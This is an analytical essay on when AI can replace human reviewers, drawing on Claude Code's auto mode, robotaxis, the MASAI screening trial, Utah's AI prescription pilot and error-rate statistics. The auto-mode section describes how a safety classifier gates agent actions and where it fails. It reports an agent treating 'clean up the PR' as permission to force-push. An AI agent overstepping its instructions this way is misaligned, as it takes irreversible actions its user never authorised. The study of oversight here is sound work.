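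These cases can also show whether a team is losing its ability to judge. Suppose ten reviewers each decide 40 past claims without AI every year, and the share they get right falls from 80% one year to 70% the next. With 400 decisions a year, that drop is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100, the same drop would be about 1.6 standard errors, too few to rule out chance with confidence. The cases should be new each year but equally difficult.

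Someone has to supervise these tests. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Supervised tests may also help in hiring. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of an online programming site where nothing prevented them from using AI. Its findings suggest that whether someone qualifies for contests that forbid AI distinguishes people who use it to support their practice from those who use it to avoid practising, even though both groups can produce the same work with AI.

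## Deciding whether a human role is temporary

Unaided practice and supervised tests cost money, and how long they are worth paying for depends on how long the organisation will need human judgement. If a model can soon be used without reviewers, the current reviewers need to keep their skill for only a few years. If the need for reviewers will last, the organisation also has to train their successors.

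People who expect the human role to end point out that models keep improving and that reviewers often add little. Those who expect it to last tend to cite tacit knowledge. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, for instance, argues that AI can use such knowledge only after someone puts it into words. Both sides often assume that everyone in the loop is there for the same reason.

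### Knowing something and having the right to decide

A planner may need to check a model's rota because the planner knows that two nurses quarrelled yesterday and the model doesn't. That reason for the check disappears once the model has the same facts and weighs them equally well. A surgeon, however, would still have to ask for a patient's consent even if a model could predict the answer almost perfectly, because a prediction does not give anyone permission to operate.

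| Why a person is involved | Example | What could end the role |
|---|---|---|
| They know or notice something the model does not | A nurse who sees that a baby looks unwell | Better data, sensors or training for the model |
| They have the authority to decide | A judge who sends a defendant to jail | A change in the law |
| They answer for the result | A doctor who signs a prescription | Someone else who accepts the liability and can pay |
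| The decision concerns their own life or property | A patient who agrees to surgery | The person's own choice to delegate it |

Better models can end a human role only if it exists because the person knows something the model doesn't. If a law or contract requires the role, better models may give people a reason to change that requirement, but people still have to change it. For example, the EU's duty of human oversight, once it applies, will cover high-risk systems regardless of their accuracy.

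Many roles combine these reasons. A doctor who signs a prescription contributes medical knowledge and also answers for the decision. A hospital that tests only the doctor's accuracy might conclude that the signature adds nothing and remove it, leaving nobody clearly liable for a serious mistake. The opposite error is to keep a reviewer "for accountability" who has no power over the decision but takes the blame when it goes wrong, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

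### How Claude Code stopped asking permission

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 the company handed most of these approvals to an automated check called auto mode. New sessions on individual and team plans started in this mode from 14 August, while large business customers could opt in, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

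Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the check worked:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder needed no approval, since users can undo such edits.
2. Riskier actions went to a classifier, a second language model that allowed or blocked each one. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not talk it into a bad decision.
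3. The classifier made a quick decision that leaned towards blocking. If it wanted to block, it reasoned through the case again. This second look cut the share of harmless actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.
4. After a block, the agent looked for a safer way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, brought a person back in.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier did equally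 well throughout.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this setting, people added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were less useful where the classifier failed, rejecting 5% of the commands it missed but 15% of those it caught.

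The testers worked in an environment built for the study, though, and a developer whose own database is about to be deleted may read more carefully. The study also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

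### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, but tests with planted commands show that people approve dangerous ones too. When Claude presents a plan and asks whether to go ahead, however, users reject it 39% of the time.

People can give a plan more attention than a command, because they see one plan for every few dozen commands. A plan also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any model, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge that the model has in abundance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found the same division of labour, with people typically making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of the decisions about how to do it.

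The 39% shows that people still exercise judgement over plans, but it doesn't measure how good that judgement is. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones, and some users may have rejected a plan just to add a detail.

The classifier also makes mistakes about what the user wants. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The agent treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although only the user could say whether the request covered that.

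Auto mode therefore ended a checking role that people performed badly, and left authority over the task with the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier account also conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Few users did so, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

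### Chess, robotaxis and mammograms

Chess is the standard example of a human role that faded. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which players could consult a program. In 2005 two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov concluded that working well with the machine could matter more than the strength of either the player or the program, and writers on the future of work took up the idea. But the programs kept improving. In correspondence chess, where players may use them, leading players now draw nearly all their games, so it is hard to see what the person contributes.

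In chess teams that paired a person with a program, the person's role depended entirely on knowing when the program was wrong. People still play each other without assistance, and no program can replace them, because spectators want to see a contest between people.

Robotaxi companies removed safety drivers but kept other staff. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. When a car's software can't determine something with confidence, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a query to a remote worker, who answers but doesn't steer the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars.

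A team this small can serve that many cars only while the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars asked for confirmation before crossing junctions without working lights, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. An organisation that keeps a small team for exceptions has to plan for events that cause many exceptions at once.

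Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had to reverse its decision to remove safety drivers. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permit to run cars without drivers, and Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. When it resumed driving in 2024, it was able to put safety drivers back behind the wheel because its cars still had steering wheels and people still knew how to drive.

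The most careful experiment has been in breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. The AI procedure cut readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading.

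Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which a better reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but there was no sign that AI made screening worse. The trial is good evidence that most images no longer need a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial didn't test removing the first reader.

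### Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI system that covers about 190 medicines. Patients choose one that a doctor has already prescribed for them, answer some questions and pay $4. The state set aside some of its rules for the trial and planned to withdraw physicians in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone. The system then works alone except when its rules require a clinician. But Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* counts patients instead of requests, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill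 pilot program in Utah* describes checks on a 10% sample in the second stage.

After seven months, the trial was still in its first stage. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the recommendations the first had not agreed with, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic publicly claims 97% agreement with doctors. If that is the same figure, it is lenient, because it includes renewals that one doctor questioned and another accepted.

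The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a clinician, and physicians thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more cases. That would save patients time, but the system could also approve more cases that are dangerous.

By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians had disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2% of them. These figures don't show that any patient was harmed. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

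A more basic limitation of the physicians' agreement is that they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be safe. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. A physician who reads only the AI's interview with the patient would also miss a worrying blood test, and so would agree with the AI. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' records, and compared the AI's information with what prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a medicine. That is the fair comparison, since a busy doctor may not open the record either.

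Other objections are not about accuracy. In April, the state's medical licensing board demanded that the trial stop and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. Officials then set up a joint working group with the board. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can complain about a named, licensed person. With Doctronic, responsibility could fall on the company, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. Those terms cap damages and disclaim a doctor-patient relationship, although the company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

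Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the medicines low-risk but warns that one approval soon leads to wider use. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October Utah authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case.

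### Tests for ending a role

An organisation that wants to remove a reviewer should first ask why it has one. If the reviewer is there partly to provide authority or accountability, the organisation has to decide who will take that over, and an accuracy test can't settle that. Four tests are useful for the part of the role that rests on knowledge.

1. Compare the person, the model and the two together on the same cases. The person must have the information they would have in real work, unlike the physicians in Utah who saw only what the AI had collected. The cases that only one of the two gets right matter most, because they show what the organisation would lose.
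2. Look at the worst errors separately. Suppose that in 1,000 cases people make 20 mistakes costing £100 each, while the model makes only five, four of which cost £100 and one £50,000. The model is wrong a quarter as often, but its mistakes cost 25 times as much.
3. Arrange to notice if the model gets worse, or if the work changes. Once reviewers stop looking, their corrections no longer provide that information.
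4. Keep a way back. Somebody has to be able to stop the system, and enough people must still know how to do the work.

Removing a role in parts is usually better. The Swedish trial dropped the second reader only for low-risk images, and Claude Code's users can keep manual approval for work on live systems. A hospital could let its model handle ordinary shift swaps while planners continue to draw up the Christmas rota.

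### How many cases without an error are enough

Serious errors are rare, so a test may not produce any. A simple formula gives the highest error rate that a clean record still leaves plausible. If a model makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* cases without a serious error, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

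*p* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on an error rate when no errors have been observed. The limit is three divided by the number of cases, so after 3,000 cases without a serious error, it is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A model that really made one serious error per 1,000 cases would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in 3,000.

Under this rule, even if the physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 requests of Utah's plan, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 renewals. If they found none in the next 1,000 either, the limit would fall to about 1 in 420. That might be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a heart medicine.

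Whether a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the number of decisions and on how often people make such errors. In the claims office with 10,000 decisions a month, that rate would allow ten serious errors a month. If the office's reviewers let through 20, the model would still be an improvement.

The formula also assumes that checkers catch every serious error. If they catch only 30%, 3,000 cases with no detected errors provide no more evidence than 900 thoroughly checked ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300. A single serious error raises the number of cases needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit from 3,000 to about 4,740. The cases must also resemble future ones, so 3,000 summer rotas are poor evidence about rotas for a winter when half the ward's staff are off sick.

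Testing in advance is impractical for very rare disasters. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers did. Companies could not drive that far before launching a service, so they had to rely on more common events, such as minor crashes, and keep collecting evidence after removing the safety drivers.

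### Noticing when the model gets worse

A role that ended for good reasons may become necessary again. The developer may replace the model, customers may start sending in a different kind of claim, or staff may change their minds about what is fair. Whenever the model changes, a company can rerun its original comparison using stored cases with known answers. Rerunning it won't reveal a change in the work, because the stored cases predate that change.

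To detect a rise in the model's error rate, people need to check a random sample of new decisions. Suppose a claims office checks 300 a month and the model normally gets 1% wrong, so checkers expect about three errors. If the rate rises to 3%, they will find about nine. At the old rate, they would find at least nine by chance less than once in 200 months. If the rate only doubles to 2%, they will find about six. They would find at least six by chance about one month in twelve at the old rate, so the office would have to combine several months of checks before drawing a conclusion. If it can't wait that long, it needs a larger sample.

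The organisation should decide in advance what result would return the work to people, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain a bad month away. Claude Code has a simple rule of this kind, which brings a person back after three consecutive blocks. The organisation will also need people who can still do the job. The checkers who decide sampled cases before seeing the model's answer get some of the practice that automation took away, although 300 cases a month won't maintain a large team's skills.

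### Claims that people will always be needed

Predictions that some task would always need a person have often been wrong. Dreyfus was wrong about how well computers could play chess. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers would find hard, because nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. Within six years, Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads. Such predictions usually failed because people assumed that a task would be hard for any machine if they couldn't state its rules.

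The Brookings commentary repeats this mistake, although Spangher and colleagues' results on story votes suggest that models have already learned unstated preferences from examples. The commentary's main evidence comes from 102 trials of employment programmes, where the programmes' recorded features explained only about 30% of the variation in results. It suggests that practitioners' tacit knowledge may account for much of the rest. That is possible, but estimates from separate trials also vary because of chance and unrecorded conditions, and the commentary does not separate these causes.

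Predictions that people would soon be unnecessary have failed too. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read images better than they could within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists, and a hospital that had followed his advice would now be short of them. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and somebody must accept responsibility for the diagnosis even when a model reads the images well.

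Collins gives a better reason to expect a lasting human role. The norms behind collective tacit knowledge keep changing, so a model trained on last year's decisions has learned last year's norms. If nurses come to feel that parents of small children should no longer have first choice of holidays, even a model that copies the old rotas perfectly will produce the wrong rota. A model with access to the nurses' complaints and conversations might pick up the change, but only after the nurses have changed their view.

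This argument justifies less human involvement than people often assume. It requires that members of the community be able to correct the model, but they could do this by reviewing a sample of rotas every few months and discussing the ones they dislike. Nobody would need to approve each rota. The argument also does not apply to questions whose answers do not depend on what people think, such as whether a patient has a collapsed lung.

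### Institutions and the pace of change

Laws, professions and workplaces may keep the human role in place even when a model passes every test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the speed of model progress. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove these obstacles and people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. If clinical trials delay a drug that AI discovered, for example, the next step is to ask whether testing could be quicker without being less safe.

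Their position fits the cases above. A capable system was not enough to remove physicians from prescription renewals in Utah. The state also had to suspend rules, choose the stages of the change and answer an angry licensing board. Their position also implies that a legal requirement for a person explains why a role exists today but doesn't justify keeping it for ever. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a case where protecting the status quo does harm. However, their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its outlook, so it describes a programme more than it proves a claim. Institutions can also move quickly when the only obstacle is a default setting. Anthropic, for example, announced its change to Claude Code a week before it took effect.

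Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on easily verified tasks and what it can do on open-ended work. AI companies are a good place to look for that gap, because they have the best models, few legal restrictions on using them and strong incentives to automate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own estimate, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People therefore still led roughly three-quarters of the work, but their share had fallen.

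Google DeepMind's figures suggest a slower change. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because Google DeepMind's counts code changes in which a person had any part, while the other company's describes who led the work.

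Models are also improving at research taste, one of the things people are supposed to contribute. In an internal Anthropic test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real projects, Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Both companies' percentages measure how often people were involved, not how much their involvement improved the result. To measure the improvement, a laboratory could let a random sample of low-risk changes go ahead without human steering, and have someone who doesn't know which changes were steered compare the results.
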